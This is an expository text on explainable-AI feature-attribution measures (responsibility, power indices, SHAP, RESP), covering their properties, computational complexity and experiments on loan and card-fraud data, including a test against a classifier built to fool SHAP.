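The other test checked whether each index's top features were necessary and whether they were sufficient. A group of features is necessary if changing it can change the output, and sufficient if its present values guarantee the output. The table gives the share of the 1,000 people for whom the top features passed. The bottom row gives the share for whom any group of that size would have passed.

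| Index | Top 1 necessary | Top 2 necessary | Top 3 necessary | Top 3 sufficient | Top 5 sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 98.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.4% | 98.4% |
| Holler–Packel | 30.5% | 79.2% | 100% | 40.3% | 87.7% |
| Deegan–Packel | 87.9% | 98.7% | 100% | 85.8% | 100% |
| Shapley–Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston | 98.0% | 98.9% | 100% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Best possible | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 86.2% | 100% |

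For 98% of these people, changing a single feature could change the prediction. Responsibility gives such a feature the maximum score of 1, so it was bound to match the best possible result for the top feature. Shapley–Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston were bound to match it too, because a feature that can change the output alone is critical wherever any other feature would be. The 98% is therefore a property of the decision tree and isn't evidence of how good these indices are.

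The Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel results are more informative because they show that the guarantor problem occurs in real data. For about one person in ten, the feature ranked highest by Deegan–Packel could not change the prediction alone, although another feature could. With Holler–Packel, this happened for two people in three.

Responsibility's small lead for the top two features is partly luck. For one 49-year-old whom the model predicted to earn more than $50,000, seven features tied with a responsibility of ½. The researchers broke ties by the order of the columns in the dataset, which put age and employment first, and changing those two together changes the prediction. Shapley–Shubik separated the seven, with scores from 0.066 to 0.243, but changing its top two, capital gain and age, together could not change the prediction. A high score means that a feature is important in many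 combinations, so the two highest scorers need not work as a pair.

This experiment does not show that responsibility and SHAP usually agree, because its Shapley–Shubik index uses the change-based value function and so equals the corrected Shapley value, not the SHAP score. Biradar and colleagues did not compare their indices with SHAP. They say such a comparison is not possible because SHAP splits a feature such as occupation into a yes-or-no feature for each category and scores each one.

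Huang and colleagues compared scores based on minimal change sets with ordinary SHAP, using a measure of rank agreement that gives most weight to the top five features. On a dataset about repeat offending, agreement ranged fairly evenly from poor to perfect. Replacing Shapley's average with Banzhaf's, while keeping the same value function, often left the top features unchanged. This is further evidence that the value function matters more than the method of averaging.

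### Counting sufficient sets instead

In a later paper, Biradar and colleagues apply responsibility, Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel to minimal sufficient sets. They argue that a single sufficient set can mislead. The applicant who qualified for a loan on three grounds might be told only that age and purpose guaranteed the approval, and could not tell whether the credit score mattered. Holler–Packel gives all four features the same score, since each is in one minimal sufficient set. Deegan–Packel, like sufficient responsibility, scores credit and balance twice as high as age and purpose.

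Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, arrived at two of these indices independently. They divide by the number of minimal sufficient sets, so their version of Holler–Packel is the share of sets that contain the feature. They consider this easy to explain to non-experts. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a man earns less than $50,000, and the minimal sufficient sets are {education, hours} and {education, marital status}. Education scores 1, and hours and marital status score ½ each. SHAP and LIME, another attribution tool, gave a score to his relationship status, which is in neither set.

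Biradar and colleagues tested their indices against an attack that other researchers designed to fool SHAP and LIME. Both tools probe a model with artificial inputs, many of which don't resemble real data. The attacker builds a classifier that discriminates on realistic inputs but not on the rest. On data about criminal defendants in Florida, the classifier used only race for realistic inputs and two irrelevant decoy features for the others. SHAP ranked race first for 42% of the test cases, compared with 87% for Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel and 95% for sufficient responsibility.

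Sufficient responsibility's 95% overstates how well it singled out race, because the test allowed ties. Sufficient responsibility also ranked one of the decoys first in 61% of cases, so race must have tied with that decoy in more than half of all cases. Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel ranked the same decoy first in only 15%.

Sufficient sets also depend on artificial inputs. Yu and colleagues point out that a sufficient set must guarantee the output for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur in practice. This can make the sets longer than they need to be for real applicants.

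### Criteria for choosing an index

Létoffé and colleagues discuss nine properties that a feature score might have and treat the two that SHAP lacks as mandatory. The scores must not depend on how the classes are numbered, and a feature must have a non-zero score if and only if it is relevant. All six indices meet both requirements, so these requirements can't be used to choose among them.

Another of the nine properties does separate them. It requires an index to give the same scores whether we calculate it from change sets or from sufficient sets. Létoffé and colleagues test it on a small classifier that we can read as a bank. The bank approves applicants who have a steady income and either a guarantor or both savings and collateral, and this applicant has all four. The minimal change sets are {income}, {guarantor, savings} and {guarantor, collateral}. The minimal sufficient sets are {income,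 guarantor} and {income, savings, collateral}. The scores below are for income, guarantor, savings and collateral, in that order, with Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel divided by the number of sets:

| Index | From change sets | From sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1, ½, ½, ½ | ½, ½, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Holler–Packel | ⅓, ⅔, ⅓, ⅓ | 1, ½, ½, ½ |
| Deegan–Packel | ⅓, ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ | 5/12, ¼, ⅙, ⅙ |
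| Shapley–Shubik | 7/12, ¼, 1/12, 1/12 | 7/12, ¼, 1/12, 1/12 |
| Banzhaf | ⅝, ⅜, ⅛, ⅛ | ⅝, ⅜, ⅛, ⅛ |

Under Holler–Packel, the top feature even changes from the guarantor to income. Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf pass, as the proof about reversed orders guarantees. Létoffé and colleagues consider these two the most interesting indices because of their properties.

One practical reason to want this property is that change sets can be easier to list than sufficient sets. The property is more doubtful as a test of whether an explanation is good, because an index that has it loses the difference between necessity and sufficiency. Income's two responsibility scores, 1 and ½, preserve that difference.

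In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of index for a given explanation understudied. One of their principles, success, requires that at least one player get a non-zero score in any game where some group has a non-zero value. The simplest index scores each player by how much the full group's value changes when that player is removed, and it fails this requirement. If we value a group of features by whether it guarantees the output, this index is the but-for test, which gives every feature a score of zero for the customer with two sufficient reasons for rejection. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices meet the requirement whenever adding players never lowers a group's value, which is true of both the change-based and the guarantee-based games.

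Naudot and colleagues also warn against comparing scores across different groupings of the features, because each grouping creates a new game. The bank in the earlier example could store three credit reports as one feature or as three, and these would be different games.

Further axioms may narrow the choice of measure but still leave more than one. For database queries, Bienvenu and colleagues propose two additional properties concerning minimal supports. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) notes that the usual Shapley measure and a family of weighted sums all satisfy the extended list, yet can give the same fact different scores.

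## Which measure is harder to compute?

Several measures satisfy the axioms, so we can also compare how hard they are to compute. Degree of responsibility requires a search for the feature's smallest minimal change set, whereas a Shapley value requires a sum over every set of the other features. If a model has 30 yes-or-no features, each feature's sum has about 537 million terms. The search can be much shorter, since checking whether a feature's responsibility is at least ⅓ only requires trying the 436 contingencies with up to two changes.

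*What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* points out that, in general, testing whether a responsibility is at least 1/k takes about nᵏ steps for n features. This is feasible when k is 2 or 3. But with 30 features, the test for 1/15 involves 268 million contingencies, half the number of terms in the Shapley sum.

### Searching and counting

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the worst-case running time grows with the size of the input. If it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, the problem takes polynomial time, which usually counts as practical. Three harder classes matter here:

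- NP contains the yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂ᵖ, contains questions such as "is there a move that wins whatever the opponent replies?", where checking a proposed answer means ruling out every reply.
- #P contains the questions that ask how many solutions there are, instead of whether there is one.

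A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. In coNP, the counterpart of NP, every "no" answer has a short proof. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for a complete problem in any of these classes.

Counting solutions is at least as hard as searching for one, since a count above zero shows that a solution exists. It is probably much harder. Seinosuke Toda proved that a machine that could count solutions could also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time.

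### The cost of finding a cause

The three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition differ in cost:

| Version | Is this fact a cause? (two-valued variables) | Is this fact a cause? (any variables) | Is this set of facts a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | causes are always single facts |
| Updated | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | NP-complete | D₁ᵖ-complete |

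The results in the top row are by Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz. A problem in one of the D classes combines two questions that must both have the answer "yes". For D₁ᵖ, one question is in NP (does changing this set alter the outcome?) and the other is in coNP (does every smaller set fail?). D₂ᵖ has the same form one level up the polynomial hierarchy, with Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ in place of NP and coNP.

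Under the original version with two-valued variables, the short proof is the contingency itself. We run the model once with the contingency alone, to check that the outcome stays the same, and once with the candidate changed too. With more values, we must also try every way of resetting the intermediate variables to check AC2(b), which moves the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A classifier has no intermediate variables, so two runs are always enough to check a contingency.

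The updated version requires checking every part of the contingency, which makes it hard to compute even for a classifier. The hardness proof in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* uses only independent yes-or-no variables and one formula, which amounts to a classifier with yes-or-no features. For such classifiers, the updated causes are the members of minimal change sets, so deciding whether a feature belongs to at least one of these sets is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

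*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* lists lower complexity among the modified version's advantages, but its theorems concern checking a proposed cause. A customer who asks about the balance wants to know whether it is part of any cause. For a yes-or-no classifier, this is the same membership question as before, so the modified version makes it no easier to compute.

Computing the degree of responsibility takes only a few more tests than deciding causation. A program can test whether the responsibility is at least 1/i and use each result to halve the range of possible values, so about ten tests are enough for 1,000 features. Complexity theorists describe this as a logarithmic number of queries to an oracle, an imaginary device that solves any problem in a given class in one step. For the original version, Chockler and Halpern prove that the problem is complete for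 this kind of computation with a Σ₂ᵖ oracle, and that an NP oracle is enough if the variables have two values. The updated version needs the Σ₂ᵖ oracle even then. Computing the degree of blame takes one such search for each situation the agent considers possible.

The NP-hardness arises in ordinary rules. Suppose a bank requires a steady income and at least one document from each of three pairs: A or B, B or C, and C or D. An applicant has no income and no documents. The decision depends on income only once the applicant satisfies all three pairs, which takes at least two documents, such as B and C. The missing income therefore has responsibility ⅓.

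With hundreds of documents and pairs, the smallest set of documents to add is hard to find. The documents that the applicant still lacks must not include both members of any listed pair, so adding as few as possible means leaving out the largest group that contains no listed pair. If we draw a line between any two documents that are not a listed pair, this group is the graph's largest clique, the largest set of points that are all joined to one another by lines. Finding the size of the largest clique is a well-known hard problem, and *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* uses this construction to prove that computing responsibility is just as hard.

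Sufficient responsibility is harder to check. One run of the model confirms that a proposed change alters the output, but confirming that a set of feature values guarantees the output means showing that no change to the other features alters it, which is a coNP problem. Finding the smallest sufficient set is therefore at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### SHAP scores reveal a count

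For SHAP, Bertossi and colleagues use monotone 2CNF formulas, which are much like the bank's document requirements. Such a formula is a list of conditions of the form "this feature or that one", all of which must hold, with no negations. Finding a satisfying input is trivial because setting every feature to 1 always works, but counting the satisfying inputs is #P-complete.

Suppose each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Because SHAP scores add up to the output minus the average output, they reveal the average:

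E(L) = L(input) − sum of the SHAP scores

Multiplying the average by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying inputs. A fast method for SHAP scores would therefore be a fast method for the counting problem, so computing SHAP scores is #P-hard.

We can try this on the classifier A ∨ (B ∧ C), because it is equivalent to (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ C). When all three features are 1, the SHAP scores for A, B and C are 5/24, 2/24 and 2/24, which sum to ⅜. The average output is therefore 1 − ⅜ = ⅝, so five of the eight inputs satisfy the formula.

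Responsibility is easy to compute for the input used in the proof, where every feature is 1. If every condition names two different features, violating a condition requires changing both of its features. Every feature that appears in a condition therefore has responsibility ½, which we can read directly from the formula. When every feature is 0, responsibility can be as hard to compute as the largest clique. SHAP is #P-hard in both cases because we can calculate the average output from the scores for any input.

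The result assumes independent features. Bertossi and colleagues also consider using a table of real customers as the population. Computing each expected output then takes a full pass through the table, and there are so many sets of features that this is impractical beyond about 20 features. To save time, they stop adding features to a set once all the customers who match on it have the same label. This let them compute SHAP scores for up to 30 features, although the worst-case running time is still exponential.

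### What the model's structure allows

A bank knows its own program and may be able to exploit its structure. Bertossi (2021), in *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, reports that access to the model makes SHAP tractable for decision trees but not for some other models, and that "something similar" applies to RESP, the responsibility score for features with many values. The table compares ordinary responsibility with SHAP for independent yes-or-no features:

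| Model | Responsibility | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that uses each feature once | linear time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuit | polynomial time if further changes never undo a successful one; otherwise a few NP questions are enough | polynomial time |
| Monotone 2CNF formula | easy for some inputs, NP-hard for others | #P-hard for every input |
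| Weighted threshold | coNP-complete even to tell whether it is 0 | #P-hard |

*What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* gives a method for formulas that use each feature once. It works upward from the features and keeps two numbers for each part of the formula: the fewest changes that would flip that part, and the fewest that would make it depend on the feature in question. In A ∨ (B ∧ C) with all features equal to 1, one change flips B ∧ C. The output depends on A only after that flip, so A has responsibility ½.

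Giving each occurrence of a feature its own name turns any formula into this form, but it can change the degree of responsibility. In (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r), with every feature equal to 1, p is a but-for cause with responsibility 1. If the two occurrences of p become separate features, each has responsibility ½.

A decision tree's output changes only when the input reaches a leaf with a different label. For each such leaf, we list the features whose current values conflict with the path to it. Changing only those features is enough to reach the leaf. Any change that alters the output ends at one of these leaves, so it must include every feature on that leaf's list. The minimal change sets are therefore the lists that don't contain a shorter list.

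Suppose a tree approves applicants who have a steady income and either a guarantor or collateral. It asks about income first, then about the guarantor, and about collateral only if there is no guarantor. It has two approval leaves:

| The applicant has | Changes to reach the "guarantor" leaf | Changes to reach the "collateral" leaf | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | income, guarantor | income, collateral | both |
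| a guarantor only | income | income, guarantor, collateral | {income} |

In the bottom row, the path to the second leaf requires the applicant to have no guarantor, so the list includes giving up the guarantor. We discard this list because it contains {income}.

A decision tree can't have more minimal change sets than leaves, so responsibility, Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel can all be computed quickly from those sets. Sufficient responsibility is harder to compute because a sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every minimal change set. Finding the smallest sufficient set is therefore the hitting-set problem, for which no fast general method is known.

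SHAP is also easy to compute for a tree, because the average output is a sum over leaves. But this advantage can disappear if we replace the expected output with the change-based value function to give irrelevant features a score of 0. Suppose a tree first splits on which of many loan products the applicant wants. This applicant chose one that the bank no longer offers. Each of the others requires two particular documents, and the applicant has none of them. The choice of product is critical in any set that also includes both documents for some other product, so its Banzhaf index depends on the number of such sets. A set fails if, for every other product, it lacks at least one of the two documents. Counting the sets that fail is the monotone 2CNF problem again, so this index is #P-hard to compute on a tree whose SHAP scores take polynomial time.

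Deterministic and decomposable circuits are more general than trees. In a decomposable circuit, the inputs to an AND gate share no features, so their averages multiply if the features are independent. In a deterministic circuit, the inputs to an OR gate are never both 1, so their averages add. We can write A ∨ (B ∧ C) in this form as A ∨ (¬A ∧ B ∧ C), and its average is ½ + ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅝.

SHAP also needs the average for every set of fixed features, but the Shapley formula gives equal weight to all sets of the same size. A program can therefore compute SHAP in polynomial time by passing one total per size through the circuit instead of one average per set.

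The same method can count how many sets of k other features alter the output when changed, both with the candidate feature left alone and with it changed too. If further changes never undo a successful one, the smallest k for which the two counts differ is the size of the smallest contingency. Without that condition, the counts can be equal even when a contingency of size k exists, so the method can miss it. A program can still check quickly whether a proposed change set is minimal, so finding the responsibility takes a logarithmic number of NP queries, which is one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy than the general case.

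In *Score-based Explanations of Classification Outcomes and Answers to Database Queries*, Lackner (2023) describes RESP as typically harder to compute than SHAP in theory, though possibly much faster in practice. The theoretical claim is plausible for circuits on which SHAP takes polynomial time, but it doesn't hold for monotone 2CNF formulas when every feature equals 1.

**Weighted thresholds.** Many credit scorecards give points for each requirement an applicant meets and approve anyone who reaches a threshold. Suppose the requirements are worth 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8 points, the threshold is 12, and an applicant meets none of them. The 1-point requirement matters only if some of the others add up to exactly 11, as 3 + 8 and 5 + 6 do. It therefore belongs to two minimal change sets, each with three requirements, and its responsibility is ⅓. If the 8 becomes a 10 and the threshold rises to 13,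 no combination of the others adds up to the 12 points needed, so its responsibility falls to 0.

Both cases depend on whether we can split the larger numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is the NP-complete problem PARTITION. One such split proves that the 1-point requirement matters, but we have to rule out every such split to prove that it never does. Deciding whether a feature's score is 0 is therefore coNP-complete. This holds for all six indices because a feature that scores 0 on one scores 0 on the others.

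Computing exact scores can be even harder. Biradar and colleagues cite earlier proofs that computing the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices is #P-complete for these models. They prove the same for Holler–Packel by matching each successful split to one minimal change set containing the 1-point feature. They also prove that computing Deegan–Packel and Johnston is #P-hard, using cases where all successful splits have the same size.

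SHAP is #P-hard here too, because its scores can be used to count the combinations that reach a threshold. Subtracting the counts for two neighbouring thresholds gives the number of combinations that add up to exactly the lower one. The difficulty comes from explaining the yes-or-no decision. If the bank explained the total points instead, Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models would give each SHAP score in one multiplication.

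Responsibility is easier to compute for a real scorecard than these results suggest. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can tabulate the totals reachable with each number of features and read the responsibilities from the table. The problem can be hard only when the weights have many digits. Even then, the highest responsibilities are easy to compute, because adding the features with the largest weights first gives the size of the smallest change set. Only features that belong to no change set of that size can be difficult.

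### Sampling an average, searching for a minimum

SHAP is much easier to estimate than to compute exactly. With independent features, we can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random person from the population.
2. Give that person the applicant's values for every feature that comes before the one we are scoring.
3. Run the model, change the feature we are scoring to the applicant's value, and run the model again.
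4. Record the difference, and average the differences over many draws.

For a yes-or-no classifier, each difference is −1, 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sampled average, about 3,000 draws put the estimate within 0.05 of the true score with 95% probability. Estimating one feature's score takes the same number of draws whether there are 10 features or 10,000, although scoring every feature takes more work. Reducing the error to at most 0.01 takes 25 times as many draws.

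The guarantee limits the size of the error but doesn't ensure that the features are ranked correctly. Each feature of the ten-feature OR classifier has a SHAP score of about 0.0001, so an error of 0.01 is enough to make these features indistinguishable from ones the model ignores.

Biradar and colleagues say that simple sampling also approximates their indices well, but that the guarantees differ because most of their schemes have to estimate a count of causes. Even a small error can be too large for the raw Holler–Packel index, because the index divides by 2ⁿ⁻¹. With 30 features, a feature in 1,000 minimal change sets scores about 0.000002.

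Responsibility is harder to estimate by sampling than a Shapley value because it depends on the size of the smallest change set containing the feature, so the sample must include a set of that size. A Shapley value is an average, which can be estimated without drawing any particular set. Suppose a model has 100 features, and one of them belongs to a single minimal change set of five features and to many of 20. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose the other four features in the smaller set. Even if we sampled only groups of four, 3,000 random draws would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the right one. A search that finds only the larger sets would put the feature's responsibility at 1/20 instead of 1/5.

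Such a search does give a lower bound on responsibility. A minimal change set of 20 features proves that each member's responsibility is at least 1/20, however the program found the set. To get an upper bound, the program can try every small contingency. With 100 yes-or-no features, each feature has 4,951 contingencies of up to two changes, and if none of them works, its responsibility is at most ¼. For a member of the change set, responsibility is then between 1/20 and ¼. Narrowing the range soon takes much more computation, since ruling out ¼ means trying another 156,849 contingencies. An image has far more pixels than this model has features, and ReX only approximates their responsibility.

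## How did a responsibility score compare with SHAP on credit data?

In 2020, Bertossi and colleagues set out to evaluate SHAP on financial data. Because SHAP is computationally demanding (computing it exactly is #P-hard), they also proposed a responsibility score, and they tested both on data about loan applicants and card transactions. Features in these data can have dozens or thousands of possible values, but degree of responsibility works best when a feature has only two, so they first had to adapt it.

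### Born in Luxembourg

In one example, a bank rejects Alice's loan application. A clerk searches the records of millions of earlier customers and finds one who matched Alice in every feature except place of birth. That customer was born in Luxembourg and got the loan. Alice's place of birth therefore passes the but-for test and has responsibility 1, the highest possible score. It is still a poor explanation, because almost any other birthplace would have left her without the loan. Features with many values are more likely to get this score, because only one alternative value has to change the outcome, and a feature with 200 values has 199 alternatives while a yes-or-no feature has one.

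The COUNTER score replaces the search for one successful value with an average. Keep all the applicant's other values, draw a new value for feature F from the population, and see how much the output changes on average:

COUNTER(F) = L(applicant) − E( L | every feature except F has the applicant's value )

With L = 1 for a rejection, a rejected applicant's COUNTER score is the probability that a randomly drawn value of F would have led to approval. If only a Luxembourg birthplace would have led to Alice's approval, and one customer in 100,000 was born there, her place of birth scores 0.00001. If having no recent inquiries would have led to approval, and 30% of customers have none, her inquiries score 0.3.

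### Adding contingencies

COUNTER is zero for every feature when no single change would help, as with the customer who had two sufficient reasons for rejection. The RESP score handles such cases by adding contingencies. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning*, describes the computation for a feature F roughly as follows:

1. Start with the empty contingency and compute COUNTER. If it is not zero, it is the RESP score.
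2. Otherwise, give one other feature a new value, check that the bank still rejects the application, and compute COUNTER for F in the altered application. Do this for every other feature and every value.
3. If any result is above zero, take the largest and divide it by 2.
4. If all are zero, change two other features at a time and divide by 3, and so on.

The divisor is one plus the size of the contingency, as in the original degree of responsibility. Suppose Alice is 30 and would get the loan with no inquiries if she were 35, but not at 30. If 40% of customers have no inquiries, changing her age to 35 as the contingency gives 0.4/2 = 0.2. If she would also get the loan at 45 with up to two inquiries, and 70% of customers have two or fewer, changing her age to 45 gives 0.7/2 = 0.35. RESP uses the largest result, so this is the score for her inquiries.

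For a yes-or-no feature whose values are equally likely, a random draw changes the value half the time. If all the features are like this, every RESP score is half the original degree of responsibility, so both scores rank the features in the same order.

With more values, the definition can give odd results, because it averages over values of the feature being scored but needs only one value that works for a contingency, however rare. If Alice's inquiries mattered only for people born in Luxembourg, that birthplace would count as a contingency under RESP, with no penalty for being rare. RESP can therefore still depend on the kind of lucky value that COUNTER was designed to discount, if that value belongs to another feature.

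The search also stops at the first score above zero, even a tiny one. Suppose the bank changes its model so that exactly 17 inquiries would get Alice approved at 30, and one customer in 10,000 has 17. Her inquiries can now change the decision without any contingency, but their score drops from 0.35 to 0.0001. Degree of responsibility can't drop this way, because a smaller minimal change set never lowers it.

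SHAP averages a feature's effect over every order in which the n features can be added, and the orders that add it last contribute COUNTER/n to its score. With 23 features, the other 22 positions also contribute, and their contributions depend on people who may differ from the applicant in several features at once.

### Which population?

Both scores need a probability distribution over customers, and Bertossi and colleagues considered two. The product distribution uses the frequency of each value in the data and treats the features as independent. The empirical distribution is the data table itself, so any combination of values that isn't in the table has probability zero.

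RESP fails under the empirical distribution because it depends on the table containing near-twins of the applicant. For a non-zero score without a contingency, the table must contain someone who got the other decision and differs from the applicant in only one feature. With a contingency of c features, that person may differ in up to c + 1. Bertossi and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often such a person exists. For 10,000 customers and 30 features with ten values each, the chance that a random applicant has any non-zero score with a contingency of up to eight features is at most about 2 in 10,000. (They print 2 in 100,000, but their formula gives ten times that.) The theorem exaggerates the problem because it draws applicants uniformly from all 10³⁰ combinations, while real applicants resemble each other more closely. But even when a near-twin exists, there may be only one. If the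 Luxembourg customer is Alice's only near-twin in the table, COUNTER averages over the two of them, and Alice's place of birth scores ½.

The product distribution avoids this by including made-up applicants, some of whom could not exist. For example, one applicant in the credit data last had an inquiry 11 months ago and has had none in the past six months. To score the time since the last inquiry, COUNTER includes versions of this applicant whose last inquiry was one month ago but who had none in the past six months.

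The distribution can also change the ranking of features. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) gives a classifier with three yes-or-no features, x, y and z, that outputs 1 if at most one of them is 1. The input is (0, 0, 0), and x and y each equal 1 in half the population. The paper leaves the analysis of RESP to future work, but it is simple for this example. Changing any two features changes the output, so each feature's RESP score is half the probability that it equals 1.

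| Share of the population with z = 1 | SHAP: z | SHAP: x and y | RESP: z | RESP: x and y | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 each | 0.375 | 0.25 each | ½ each |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.15 each | 0.125 | 0.25 each | ½ each |

z drops from first place to last on both scores, even though the classifier and the input are the same. Degree of responsibility does not change. RESP loses that stability because it averages to remove lucky values.

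Cifuentes and colleagues measured how the choice of distribution affects SHAP on California housing data, using a decision tree and ranges of distributions that they estimated from samples. For 10 of 20 records, the full SHAP ranking depended on which distribution in the range they chose, even when each sample contained 12.8% of the data.

### The 1,020 high-risk applicants

The credit data come from a public challenge by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. They describe 10,459 people using 23 features, and the task is to predict who will fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. Bertossi and colleagues removed 588 people with no recorded values and set aside 1,975 of the rest for testing.

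To get a reference explanation to compare the scores with, the researchers chose an interpretable model designed by others. They could not reproduce it exactly, so they built their own version. It sorts the feature values into 165 buckets and groups the features into ten subscales, such as "delinquency". A logistic regression estimates the risk for each subscale, and another combines the ten risks into one. The reference explanation consists of the two subscales that add most to the combined risk and up to two leading features from each.

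The model labelled 1,020 people as high risk. For each of them, Bertossi and colleagues compared the top four features from RESP, SHAP and the reference explanation. They used the product distribution for RESP and the empirical one for SHAP, since each score was impractical under the other distribution. They measured agreement by the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both.

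| Lists compared | Average Jaccard coefficient |
|---|---|
| Reference and RESP | 0.276 |
| Reference and SHAP | 0.213 |
| RESP and SHAP | 0.263 |

Two lists of four have a coefficient of 0.14 if they share one feature and 0.33 if they share two. Lists of four drawn at random from 23 features would average about 0.11. All three pairs therefore agree only slightly more than random lists would. Bertossi and colleagues describe RESP as "very close" to the reference explanation, which overstates the agreement, since RESP was almost as close to SHAP.

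SHAP did slightly better on a cruder measure. Its list shared at least one feature with the reference list for 88.5% of people, compared with 86.8% for RESP. But RESP gave no answer for 101 people, because the researchers limited contingencies to one feature to save time. Among the people who did get an answer, RESP's share was about 96%. The other 101 would have needed at least three changes, so a higher limit could have given their features scores of at most ⅓.

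The reference explanation is also a questionable standard. One applicant has an "external risk estimate", a credit score from outside the model, of 61. The model puts this applicant's risk at 0.61, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The reference explanation lists two delinquency features first because the delinquency subscale adds the most to the total. According to Bertossi and colleagues, changing either of those features would not alter the label, but raising the external estimate to 81 would. By the weights they print, that change would cut the risk to about 0.37. The reference explanation doesn't reflect this because it is based only on the weight of the applicant's current bucket, not on how much lower the weight of another bucket might be.

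In this case RESP's result differed from the reference and better identified what the label depended on. Since a score can differ from the reference and be better, agreement with it is weak evidence that a score is good. Bertossi and colleagues also praise RESP for the variety of features it ranked first. Choosing features at random would produce even more variety, so variety is a merit only if the features are the right ones.

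### The feature that SHAP never ranked first

RESP and the reference explanation ranked the number of months since the last credit inquiry (excluding the past week) first more often than any other feature, while SHAP never ranked it first.

Bertossi and colleagues trace this to the layers of the SHAP sum. When the feature joins first, it adds almost nothing, because about half the people with any given value are high risk, as in the test set overall. When it joins late, usually only the applicant matches the features already fixed, so the expected output already equals the actual output and the feature adds nothing.

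They also say, mistakenly, that the middle layers carry very little weight. Each set of features in a middle layer has a tiny weight, but there are so many such sets that every layer has the same total weight, 1/23. The middle layers, like the late ones, contribute little because, with about seven buckets per feature and 1,975 people, fixing a handful of features is often enough to single out the applicant.

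RESP usually equals COUNTER, because most features need no contingency. COUNTER is also the last layer of SHAP, but under the empirical distribution that layer is nearly always zero. The experiment therefore compared a score that consists mostly of COUNTER with a version of SHAP that almost entirely lacked it.

Bertossi and colleagues suspected that the low rank of the months since the last inquiry was an artefact of the empirical distribution and would disappear under a better one. Their results with KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's fast approximation, cast some doubt on this. KernelSHAP normally fills in the missing features from a background sample without regard to the known ones, which is closer to the distribution they used for RESP, yet the months since the last inquiry still rarely came first. KernelSHAP took 0.78 seconds per person, against 19.8 for the exact calculation, but the two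 top-four lists had an average coefficient of only 0.44. Bertossi and colleagues blame the approximation, though the different treatment of missing features may be part of the reason.

### Card fraud and the number of buckets

The second dataset contains 284,807 card transactions with 30 numerical features, 28 of them anonymised. A logistic regression flagged 846 of the 28,481 test transactions as fraud. The features are so precise that two transactions rarely share a value, so the researchers sorted each feature into buckets with equal numbers of transactions. The number of buckets had opposite effects on the running times:

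| Buckets per feature | RESP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 4 minutes | no time given |
| 100 | no time given | unfinished after 24 hours |
| 500 | about 11 hours | over 16 hours |
| 8,000 | no time given | 17 minutes |

More buckets give RESP more values to try. For SHAP, they leave fewer matching transactions, so the program can stop adding features sooner.

The features that RESP ranked first hardly changed between 10 and 500 buckets, while SHAP's top features became more evenly spread as the number of buckets rose from 500 to 8,000. Bertossi and colleagues conclude that RESP is robust to the choice of buckets and SHAP is not, but the two ranges they tested share only the value 500. In the test set, a bucket holds about 57 transactions when there are 500 buckets and three or four when there are 8,000, which left very little for SHAP to average over, as in the FICO experiment. A fair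 test would also have run SHAP with 10 buckets, but that would have taken far too long.

With 500 buckets, RESP's and SHAP's lists of the top four features had an average Jaccard coefficient of 0.22. The appendix reports that the two lists shared one or two features for 84% of the transactions and none for 10.5%. The main text instead reports at least two shared features for 85%, which can't be right, because the average would then be at least 0.28. RESP's top feature was among SHAP's top four for 75.4% of the transactions.

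### A later test on the FICO data

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) also uses the FICO data, with a score much like COUNTER. A feature's responsiveness is the share of feasible changes to that feature that would lead to approval. In their example, an applicant has three loans and could reduce them to two, one or none. The model would approve the applicant with two or none, so the number of loans scores ⅔. Age scores 0 because nobody can change it at will. Every feasible value counts equally, so the score doesn't depend on how common each value is in the population.

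American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and many choose them with SHAP or similar tools. Cheon and colleagues checked whether any of the top four SHAP features could have led to approval by itself. With a logistic regression, 77.3% of these four-feature lists contained no such feature.

That figure understates SHAP's performance. No list could have passed the test for the 22.2% of rejected applicants who had no feasible route to approval, or for the 36.8% who needed to change at least two features. Among the 41.0% who could have succeeded with one change, SHAP named a suitable feature for slightly more than half. With XGBoost, a more complex model, it did so for about 70% of such applicants.

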